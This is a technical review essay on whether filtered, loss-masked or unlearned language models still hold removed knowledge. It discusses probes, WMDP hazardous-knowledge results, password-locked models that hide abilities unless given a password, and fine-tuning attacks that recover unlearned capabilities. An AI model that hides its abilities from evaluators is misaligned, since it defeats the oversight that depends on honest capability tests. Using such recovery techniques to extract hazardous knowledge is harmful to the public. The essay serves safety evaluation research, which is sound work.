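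This measure can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On one layer of ELMo, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% accurate on the random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took far fewer bits to send.

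The same worry applies to probes for a forbidden subject. "Catheter" is nearly always a medical word, so a probe can learn to flag it from any model whose hidden states distinguish it from other words. This pushes every model towards the same score and can make a filtered model look more like the unfiltered baseline than it is. *Structured but Silent* reports 94% for its probe and 83% for a classifier that only counted the words in each request. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the classifier to 39%, so the probe was detecting something beyond vocabulary, but less than the 94% suggests.

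### Medical words in models that never trained on them

In one of two probe tests, Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe to each of their models on about 2 million tokens to classify tokens as medical or not. Filtered models came close to the baseline overall. Small models trained with token filtering (masking or removal) lagged more, but the gap closed as model size increased.

They did not report a control task or a probe on an untrained model, so we can't tell how much of these scores came from the probes memorising medical words. Memorisation can't explain the scores entirely, since a probe relying only on memorised words should have done about as well on the small filtered models as on the small baseline.

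The other test used probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers on the medical research site medRxiv. Probes did much worse on models trained with token filtering than on the baseline or models trained with document filtering. They separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well on all the models.

The failure is a little surprising because Rathi and Radford counted epidemiology and public health as non-medical, so the filtered models had trained normally on text about how diseases spread. That training should have helped them somewhat to recognise infectious disease papers.

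Their explanation is that a filtered model separates "trained" tokens from "untrained" ones. In a model trained with placeholders, the vector for a word like "catheter" stays close to its random starting value because the word almost never appears in the training text. Any hidden state computed from that vector will look unusual, and a probe can learn to detect this even if the model has learned nothing about catheters. A word for a brain disorder and a word for a virus would look unusual in the same way, so this kind of recognition can't distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

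The explanation also fits the better result for document filtering. The document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, although far more contained medical tokens. Models trained on the remaining documents therefore saw many medical words in ordinary use and could learn which ones go together.

It fits masked models less well, since "catheter" appears in their training text as often as in the baseline's. If a masked model learns much about medicine from the losses on later words, it should separate neurology from infectious disease better than a model with placeholders does. In discussing both probe tests, Rathi and Radford group masking and removal together as token filtering, and report that such models struggle with this distinction. That is mild evidence against rich medical representations in masked models, and it would be stronger if they had reported how the two methods compared.

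The models in this test also had only 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the main comparison. Token-filtered models of that size did worse on the easier task too, but larger ones caught up. The same might happen with neurology and infectious disease. To check the explanation, researchers could apply a probe trained to detect medical tokens in a filtered model to other words that were rare in the model's training data, such as the vocabulary of an obscure hobby. If the probe classifies these words as medical, it is detecting unfamiliarity.

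### Learning to refuse

Refusal training is a behavioural version of the first probe test, because a model must identify a question as medical before refusing it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, masking and removal gave different results, and document filtering worked poorly. They repeated the training with three random seeds and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals on new questions.

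| Training | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Slightly fewer than the baseline | No notable increase |
| Token removal | About twice as many as the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more than for general requests | Nearly as many as for health questions |

The model trained on filtered documents had learned to refuse but not when to refuse. When the models refused with a single special token instead of a sentence, the ranking was broadly the same. Removal again did much better than the rest, masking matched the baseline, and document filtering did slightly worse, though the model trained that way now refused few general requests.

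These results are consistent with unfamiliar words triggering refusals. The filtered model, which never processed medical text in training, refuses the most, while the masked model, which processed it throughout training, refuses about as often as the baseline. This is only weak evidence that processing medical text made the masked model's internal representations of medical words more like the baseline's, because the two models could have similar refusal rates for different reasons.

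The refusal rates also differ much more than the probe scores did. This fits the warning in *What do your logits know?* (2026) that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. The probe could detect medical tokens in the baseline, but the baseline still refused far fewer health questions than the model with placeholders.

### Knowing that botulism is a disease

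The masked model's answers show the gap between recognising medicine and knowing any. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, it named bullying, peer pressure and social media as possible causes. When they asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it said that both involve temperatures below 0°C. The first answer treats botulism as something bad that people develop, which is roughly the level of understanding the probes found. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

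A model can answer wrongly even when its hidden states contain the facts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on whether a verb should be singular or plural. After 512 training steps, a probe on the hidden states was nearly perfect, while the model's own choices were still at chance. The output layer was reading the hidden state along a different direction from the one that held the information. Masking could well cause a similar gap, because training never teaches the output layer to produce the masked words where they belong.

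Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, describe a simple way for information to stay out of a model's output. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a raw score for each word. Suppose there is a direction $v$ that raises every score by the same amount $\lambda$. Moving the hidden state any distance $a$ along it then changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h + a v)\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + a\lambda \mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

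The size of $a$ could encode a fact without affecting the next word's probabilities, and a probe that reads along $v$ would find that fact. A model can therefore hold information without expressing it, but this example doesn't show how often real models do.

Finding such facts requires a content probe, whose labels depend on the right answer rather than the topic. In the sourdough example, the probe might have to distinguish "equal parts flour and water" from "one part flour to ten parts water". Both options are about baking and use almost the same words, so recognising the subject doesn't help. The test questions also have to cover facts that the probe's training questions did not, or the probe could have learned the answers from its own training. The researcher also needs to compare the score with that of a model whose training data included no text about baking, because general knowledge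 is enough to rule out some wrong answers.

### Hazardous knowledge after unlearning

The best-known content probes come from work on unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024; a different Li from the lead author of the 4chan study) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The paper also introduced an unlearning method, a forerunner of RMU, that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice.

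Unlearning cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the security questions. Li and colleagues then checked whether the answers were still inside the model. They trained a linear probe at every layer on half of the questions to pick the right option, and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, both in this model and in a larger one. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the method does more than superficially hide the information.

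This is a proper test of content because all four options concern the same subject and the test questions were new to the probe. But a failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. The probe had fewer than about 2,000 questions to learn from, and it could only find answers that the model represented linearly. Scrambling the activations could make such a probe fail without removing the facts from the weights.

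Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful probe and got a different result. They rewrote the biology questions so a model had to answer in its own words. At each layer of an unlearned Zephyr-7B, they trained a new output layer, initialized from the model's own, on 80% of the questions and used it to answer the rest. An AI judge graded how much hazardous knowledge the answers contained. The new output layers recovered substantial hazardous knowledge from models unlearned with three other methods, even though those models scored nearly zero at their normal output. RMU did worse at unlearning than the other methods on this test, although it had the lowest score on the original multiple-choice questions.

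The same pattern appeared with harmless material. One question about a news story was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models trained with three different unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while probes a few layers below the output gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

The date is fairly convincing because it would be hard to guess. The biology result is less convincing. The probe was a new output layer, which for a model of this size has over 100 million weights, compared with roughly 16,000 for a four-way linear probe, and it was trained on hundreds of closely related answers. A probe that large could learn a good deal of biology vocabulary by itself, and the judge gave credit for partial answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the same probe on a model that had never seen the hazardous text, so we don't know what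 score to expect when there is nothing to recover.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, went in the opposite direction, with a very small probe and a better baseline. The method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. For each question $q$ in a set $\mathcal{K}$ that the model can answer, Dingeto took the hidden state $x_{q,c}$ at the end of the correct option, subtracted the average $\bar{x}_q$ over the wrong options, and averaged the differences:

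$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{K}} \big(x_{q,c} - \bar{x}_q\big)$$

On a new question, the probe picks the option whose hidden state lies furthest along $w$. Its baseline is its score on questions the model can't answer, which was 28% to 40% across eight models. On questions the models could answer but had been told to answer wrongly, the probe picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time.

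| Model | Right option found |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to hide answers unless given a password | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after circuit breaking | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after RMU | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after RMU | 36% |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 46% |

The probe could still detect hidden answers, but RMU lowered its score to about the level of questions the model never knew, with Zephyr-7B a little higher. The probe also passed a test that most probes are never given, of whether the model uses what the probe detects. When Dingeto added $w$ to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

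One probe finds almost nothing after RMU and another finds a lot, but both could be right. RMU may destroy the particular signal that marks an answer as correct, yet leave enough information for a large trained probe to rebuild some of the content. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some unlearned knowledge, and that the method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had.

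### A content probe for masked models

Unlearned models were once trained to predict text on the harmful subject, so they are a poor guide to models that only received such text as context. In the closest test on a model whose training data was filtered for safety, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) probed Evo2-7B, a model of DNA sequences, to see whether its hidden states carried information about how virulent a virus is. Predictions from the best layer had a correlation of 0.46 with measured virulence, and the paper concludes that the model probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

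That is a modest correlation, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. Evo2-7B beat the comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by 77%. Llama is a weak control because it is an ordinary language model and differs from Evo2-7B in far more than its exposure to viral data. Still, the result suggests that filtered models can learn some of the removed content from related data that the filter let through.

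No one seems to have published a content probe of a masked language model, but Dingeto's method could be adapted for one. A masked model can answer few medical questions, so they would provide little data for building $w$. Researchers could instead build it from subjects the model can answer questions about, such as history and physics, and then apply it to medical questions. They would need fairly large models, since Rathi and Radford found that below 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models did too poorly on medical exams for the results to be informative.

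The model trained with placeholders would be the most useful comparison, because it learns from the same unmasked words. If the probe found the right answers in the masked model but not in the placeholder model, the masked passages would be the likely source. If it found them in neither, the masked model might still have an advantage over the placeholder model that appears only when someone changes its weights, as happens with RMU.

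## What the speed of retraining can and cannot prove

If a masked model keeps something that neither prompts nor probes can find, retraining may still bring it out. Psychologists have used a similar test on people since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus described the savings effect. People relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they learned it the first time, which is evidence that some of the original learning survived.

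### Measuring savings

For a language model, savings compare two amounts of training:

$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{exposed}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps or tokens a model needs to reach a fixed score. Suppose a filtered model needs 400,000 tokens of baking text to answer 60% of sourdough questions correctly, and a masked model needs 300,000. Then $S = 1 - 300{,}000/400{,}000 = 0.25$, so exposure reduced the training needed by a quarter. A value near 1 means the ability returns almost at once, and a negative value means the masked model learns more slowly than the filtered one.

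Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found a related effect in a small neural network. The network learned 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings and then five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the first hundred. They then retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, and at first the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the retrained ones. This held even when they retrained it on only 10. Because the pairs were random, the network couldn't have learned anything about the others from the retrained ones.

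Their explanation is that the network stores each pair across many weights. Learning the new pairs moved those weights away from values that had worked for all the old ones, and retraining on some old pairs moves them back. For a very simple network with random noise on its weights, they calculated that training on one old pair improves another by about a quarter as much as training on that other pair directly. If $k$ pairs are in the retraining set, the expected early improvement on a left-out pair, relative to a retrained one, is

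$$\frac{0.25\,k}{1 + 0.25\,(k-1)}$$

which is 0.94 for 50 pairs. The effect fades as retraining continues. It also depends on the weights having once given the right answers. This is true of an unlearned model but may never have been true of a masked one, so there may be no earlier state for retraining to restore.

Retraining may be only modestly faster even when a model once had the full ability. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on German and then switched them to French. The models' accuracy on German soon fell to about what they would have scored without usable audio. When retrained on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French. They needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English instead of German, so most of the saving came from the earlier training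 on German in particular.

The researchers then swapped layers between the German-first models and the French-only ones. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the lowest layers, which process sounds before the model has identified any speech sound. The German-first models had apparently kept their sensitivity to the sounds of German more than their knowledge of German words. A masked model could similarly relearn a subject faster because it is skilled at reading about it, even if it has stored no facts.

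Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured how much faster a model relearns single facts it has partly forgotten. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", then partly forgot them while learning other new facts. As a control, Zhou trained the model on the same names and answers without ever pairing them. Relearning the paired facts took less training than learning them after the control, and the difference was about 18% of the training needed to teach a new fact. Learning a wrong answer to the same question first gave no detectable advantage, so the saving probably came from the pairing and not from familiarity with the words or the question.

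The model had learned these facts as ordinary targets, to at least 90% accuracy, yet this earlier learning saved less than a fifth of the work in retraining. So a small saving in a masked model would be weak evidence that the model had stored nothing. Zhou's design could also test masking directly if it included another group of facts, with the correct pairings shown under a loss mask.

### Abilities under a wrapper

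Savings can be much larger when later training hides an ability without damaging it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to count the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting the "a"s and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this a wrapper, because the old ability still works underneath it.

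The fine-tuned models often stopped giving the number of "a"s, but a linear probe could still read it from their activations. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring the correct answers back. Retraining restored the ability within 1,000 steps if the original training had included plenty of "b" counting, and in about 3,000 if it had included hardly any. A model that had never learned to count "a"s needed about 4,500 steps, so retraining took about a third fewer steps in the slow case and more than three quarters fewer in the fast ones.

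Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist under the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then suppressed them (higher learning rate) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
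| Learned twists, then suppressed them (lower learning rate) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models look the same before retraining and much the same after 3,000 steps. They differ clearly only in between, so the number of steps saved depends on the target score the researcher picks. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories, so the exact gaps between the models are uncertain.

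Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested how well fine-tuning recovers an ability that a model is known to have. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject also improved performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

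Most of these models had the ability first and learned to hide it later. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models that hid the ability from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. Like these small models, a masked model never shows the ability before retraining, so anything it has stored might return more slowly than the main experiments suggest. The researchers also caution that their training made the hidden abilities unusually prominent, which may have made them easier to unlock.

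In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) later found a similar recovery when they trained unlearned models on unrelated data, which almost completely restored the models' scores. Unrelated text doesn't contain the answers, so most of the unlearned knowledge must still have been in the weights.

All these models had once learned to show the ability in question. But a model can also learn quickly without any stored knowledge of it, so researchers need a test in which the retraining data can't supply the answers.

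### Testing facts that the retraining did not teach

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test. They point out that relearning time usually lacks a reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 100 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast enough to show that the fact was hidden rather than removed. They therefore retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and test it on others. As in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, any improvement on the left-out facts must come from something already in the weights.

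The retraining test works only if the retraining facts give no clue to the test facts. One dataset used for it contains questions about when twentieth-century events happened. The years of other events don't reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. To measure what came back, they gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

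$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the test facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the test facts}}$$

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

The researchers also checked that the model wasn't learning the answers from the retraining itself. They assigned random birth years to random names, took a model that had never seen these pairs, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. With so few questions, and with the best result picked from many settings, we would expect a score slightly above chance even from a model with no information about the answers.

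The test can still miss stored information. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if the model hides each fact in a different way, because retraining on some facts would then not help with the others. They tried a fairly hard case, in which a model hid some people's birth years but still gave other people's. Unlearning had cut accuracy on the hidden years from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

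How the model first learned a fact also matters. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the random birth years and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. They suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove. An experiment that adds invented facts late in training could therefore be misleading about facts learned in pretraining.

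A researcher could fine-tune a masked model and a placeholder model on half of the masked facts and test both on the other half. If only the masked model improved beyond guessing, it must have stored some of the details. If neither improved beyond guessing but the masked model learned the first half faster, its advantage would more likely come from skill at reading about the subject. The test doesn't work well for skills such as coding, because practice on one problem teaches a model to solve others.

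Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter than their test. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $\theta$ is the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

$$I(\theta; Y) = 0$$

meaning that the weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different. Masking will usually fail this standard. If a masked sentence had said "rye" instead of "flour", the losses on later words would have been slightly different, and so would the weights. That doesn't mean an attacker could get the ingredient back out.

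### What else changes the speed

Retraining can teach a model new facts as well as recover what it had stored. In the invented sourdough example, suppose both models spend 250,000 tokens learning facts that neither had stored. The masked model then needs only 50,000 more tokens and the filtered model 150,000. Exposure reduced the total from 400,000 to 300,000, a saving of a quarter, but it saved two thirds of the tokens it could affect. A model that needs a long retraining run to reach parity may therefore still have had a large head start. Retraining text can also help through its wording, even when it is off-topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recover forgotten answers after training on similarly worded examples about different people or things.

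A generally better model may learn any new subject faster. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with Selective Gradient Masking, which confines forget-domain knowledge to a small set of weights and then deletes them. (Despite its name, this method doesn't mask the loss.) The resulting model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, so slow relearning might only have shown that it was a weaker model. To control for this, the researchers repeated the retraining with filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general text matched that of the weaker model. Tests of models trained with loss masking could use the same control.

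A poorly chosen learning rate can create savings or conceal them. Jain and colleagues' untrained control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. If they had tested only the lower rate, the control would have seemed unable to learn the task, and the savings would have seemed close to 100%. Deeb and Roger found the reverse problem with RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder. The defended model did as well as the original after they searched over many learning rates and training lengths, but a single bad setting could have made the knowledge seem to be gone.

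The result can depend on which never-exposed model is used for comparison. If a placeholder model needs 320,000 tokens to reach the sourdough score, the masked model needs about 6% fewer tokens instead of 25% fewer. The 25% figure includes whatever the masked model learned from the harmless words around the recipes, which the placeholder model also saw. Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining all three kinds of model needed.

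*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) warns that an image classifier may recover a forgotten class well simply because its general features suit the class, and therefore also reports how far recovery exceeds that of a model never trained on it. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images. After the same amount of relearning, the unlearned generators produced more of the forgotten images than the retrained ones when the images were faces, but fewer when they were handwritten digits.

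Models may also start retraining from different scores. In Zhou's experiment, the model still slightly favoured the learned facts before retraining, by a margin larger than the savings Zhou later measured. The savings remained after statistical adjustment for this margin, but the adjustment relies on some extrapolation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids much of the problem by comparing model versions with nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

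### Words with very low scores

Matching models by their loss is harder, because training lowers the scores of words that are never targets. A masked model might therefore give "flour" a tiny probability everywhere, but still a much higher one in a bread recipe than in a court report. The first steps of retraining would then mostly raise the word's probability in every context.

Shilov and colleagues correct for this with output-bias calibration. They add one adjustable number $b_v$ to the raw score $z_v$ of every token in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities become

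$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z + b)$$

They then train only these numbers, 50,257 in all, to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

The large weight on the retain loss prevents the correction from improving forget-domain predictions at the expense of ordinary text.

Calibration adds the same number to a word's score at every position in every text, so it can make "flour" more common overall but can't make it more likely only where it belongs. Suppose the model gives "flour" a probability of one in a million where it belongs and one in a billion elsewhere. Adding 8 to its score multiplies both probabilities by about 3,000, which cuts the loss on the word in a recipe from 13.8 to 5.8 and leaves it very rare everywhere else. If the model had given "flour" one in a million everywhere, the same correction would have made it 3,000 times as likely in court reports too, and the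 retain loss would have penalised that. Calibration therefore helps most when the model already gives a word a higher probability where it belongs.

An average loss can also be high because of a few extremely improbable words. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on each token after calibration. In their model, the loss was higher across biology text, which is better evidence of missing knowledge than a few extreme values would be.

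For masked models, calibration matters most in comparisons with document filtering. A document filter leaves some technical words in the training data as ordinary targets, while a thorough mask leaves almost none. The masked model may start retraining with much lower scores for those words, and part of the retraining would then go to raising them, which would make its savings look smaller than they are. A placeholder model has the same targets as the masked one, so this problem should largely cancel out when the two are compared.

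## How quickly masked models regain a removed capability

Only one published study, by Rathi and Radford, seems to have masked a whole subject (medicine) during training and then retrained the models on it. To catch up, the largest masked model needed about a quarter as much retraining as the placeholder model, but twice as much as the model trained on filtered documents. The first comparison suggests that masking leaves a good deal of latent knowledge, and the second suggests that it leaves none. To choose between these interpretations, we need to know what each model had learned about medicine before retraining.

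### Training models without medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because models this small can't show dangerous capabilities. They defined medicine as knowledge useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology. General biology was part of the retain domain, so the models had to lose medical knowledge while keeping the subject closest to it.

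At each size they compared an unfiltered baseline with document filtering, masking, removal and RMU.

Masking and removal need a label for every token in the training data. To get these labels, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of simpler features. They picked 600 features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that responded to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens.

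Running a model of that size over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier to imitate the labels. It combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, with a linear probe on top. Its F1 score of 0.89 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are themselves noisy, so we don't know exactly how much medical knowledge it missed. The document classifier scored 0.94, but on the easier task of deciding whether a whole document is medical.

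### Before retraining

Rathi and Radford first measured how well each model predicted medical papers. They converted the loss into a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{baseline}}$ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for removal. Masking also did better than document filtering at every size, but the paper gives masking's slowdown only on a graph, without a number.

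These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Each model trained on a number of tokens proportional to its size, so training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 30 means the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters. Because 22 million is well below the smallest of the six main sizes, the exact figure is less reliable than the ranking.

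The slowdown grew with model size for all three methods. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure for models trained without data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening at 5 billion parameters. They didn't test masking, but their result makes it less likely that Rathi and Radford's trend is limited to small models or to medicine.

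Raw loss makes masking look better than it is, so the exams and open questions that Rathi and Radford gave their largest models are a fairer test. All three filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Masking and removal also slightly lowered biology scores but had no effect on other subjects.

The open questions were common health searches, and an AI judge graded the answers. The models trained with masking or removal answered correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the baseline, depending on which of the paper's two summaries we use. Their answers were also three or four times less likely to be relevant and coherent. Document filtering reduced performance less.

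A few printed answers hint at a difference between masking and removal. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the masked model named smoking as a cause but added that the most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer. The placeholder model recommended "regular lung cleaning" and keeping the lungs out of the sun. When asked about an eye disease caused by diabetes, the masked model gave sensible advice about managing diabetes with diet and exercise, while the placeholder model's answer shifted to psychotherapy.

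Ordinary words like "smoking", "diet" and "exercise" appear near medical ones. A masked model trained with "lung cancer" in its context learns to predict "smoking" after it, so we would expect it to have this kind of knowledge. But the paper prints only five questions, and on another of them the masked model described a blood clot in an artery as an infection of the heart and liver. The models may also have learned some of these associations in chat training.

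### Retraining on medical papers

Rathi and Radford then trained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers matched the baseline's. The table gives the results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, with retraining measured as a multiple of what the RMU model needed. The last two columns apply the savings formula, each with a different model as the reference.

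| Model | Retraining to parity | Saving relative to removal | Saving relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 92% | 33% |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 88% | 0% |
| Masking | 3 | 77% | −100% |
| Removal | 13 | 0% | −767% |

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, report that recovery took less than 0.2% of the original number of training tokens in every case, and that this share falls as models grow. For the largest model, which trained on roughly 36 billion tokens, that is less than about 70 million.

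If we treat the placeholder model as the one that never saw medicine, the masked model saved 77%, much more than researchers have measured for languages or single facts that a model once knew and then partly forgot. The document-filtered model, which never read the flagged documents in any form, saved even more. Reading masked text therefore isn't necessary for large savings in this test, which makes the 77% saving weaker evidence of latent knowledge than its size suggests.

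This is probably because the document filter left a lot of medical text in the training data. The filter removed only 18% of documents, but 37% were more than a tenth medical, so at least 19% of all documents were that medical and stayed in. If documents are similar in length, the largest model trained normally on something like 700 million medical tokens, at least ten times as many as it needed in retraining. It saw less medical text than the baseline did, but still enough to learn a good deal of medicine.

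This makes the document-filtered model a poor reference for what a model without medical knowledge can do. The masked model's negative saving shows only that masking medical tokens throughout the data was harder to undo than deleting the most medical documents. That helps a developer choose between the two methods, but it is weak evidence of whether the model learned anything from the masked text.

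Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter and found a much smaller gap between filtering and removal. At the threshold that maximised the F1 score, their classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the data. They lowered the threshold until the classifier caught 99% of them, which also deleted a larger number of harmless documents. Depending on model size, the model trained with placeholders needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much retraining as the document-filtered one, compared with almost 9 times in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

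The two studies also differ in training algorithm and model size. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had about a billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with size. They also applied RMU on top of filtering, so their RMU models took about 1.4 times as much retraining as the document-filtered ones. Still, their results suggest that much of the gap between removal and document filtering depends on how thorough the document filter is. They had no masked model, so we can't tell how quickly one would have regained the capability.

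### Parity on PubMed

Also, a filtered model that matches the baseline on PubMed may still know less medicine. Retraining on PubMed quickly teaches it how research papers are worded and organised, which can make up for missing medical facts. The baseline learned its medicine from web pages and had no special practice at predicting such papers.

Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing each model on medical exam questions when it reached parity. They measured how much higher its loss on the correct answers was than the baseline's. For the placeholder model with 521 million parameters, this excess loss was 2.64 before retraining and 2.34 at parity, so most of the deficit remained. For the document-filtered model, it rose from 1.37 to 1.54. These models had learned to predict medical papers as well as the baseline did without learning much of the medicine in the exams.

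Rathi and Radford reported no exam scores after retraining, so we don't know how much medical knowledge their masked model regained. It may have needed far more training to answer health questions than to match the baseline on PubMed. A fairer comparison would also give the baseline the same PubMed training before testing it.

The retraining ratios may also be coarse. Each retraining step in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments used about 41,000 tokens, so their largest document-filtered model reached parity in only two or three steps, and the placeholder model in five or six. Rathi and Radford used steps of the same size. If their runs were similarly short, the difference between ratios of 1.5 and 3 could be only a handful of steps.

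Roland and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the amount of retraining instead of the target. They retrain every model on the same sample of about half a million tokens and measure how far its loss falls. The same test on a masked model would show how much an attacker with limited data could gain, even if no model reached parity. The test would also need exam questions, because the loss alone doesn't show whether the model gained knowledge or style.

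### What separates masking from removal

The comparison between the masked and placeholder models is cleaner, because both had the same prediction targets. At least three things besides latent knowledge from the masked text could contribute to the difference in how much retraining they need, so that difference may not measure the knowledge alone.

The most important factor is probably the medical text that the classifier missed. For example, the sentence "Feed the starter flour and water daily or hooch collects on top" uses "hooch" to mean the liquid that forms on a neglected sourdough starter. If the classifier marks "flour and water daily" but doesn't recognise "hooch" as a baking term, both models learn to predict "hooch" as usual. The masked model can learn how hooch relates to the feeding instructions because it has them in its context, while the placeholder model has only gaps in their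 place.

The masked model thus learns more from a missed token than the placeholder model does. The masked text makes that token a more informative target, but the model is still trained to predict the token as usual, so the knowledge doesn't come from context-only exposure alone.

Rathi and Radford's classifier may have missed a lot of medical text. A similar classifier that Glarou and Jaggi built for the same collection of web pages marked 9.2% of tokens as medical at the threshold that maximised its F1 score. If Rathi and Radford's classifier marked a similar share and missed about one medical token in ten, their largest model trained normally on roughly 350 million medical tokens. The missed tokens were probably less technical than average, so the model would have learned less from them than from the same number of typical medical tokens.

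Even so, by these rough estimates, differences in the medical text each model trained on could explain the order of the results, without any knowledge stored from masked text alone. The document-filtered model trained on perhaps 700 million medical tokens in their original context and recovered fastest. The masked model trained on about half as many, also in context, and needed twice as much retraining. The placeholder model trained on the same missed tokens as the masked model, but with most of the surrounding medical text removed, and was by far the slowest to recover.

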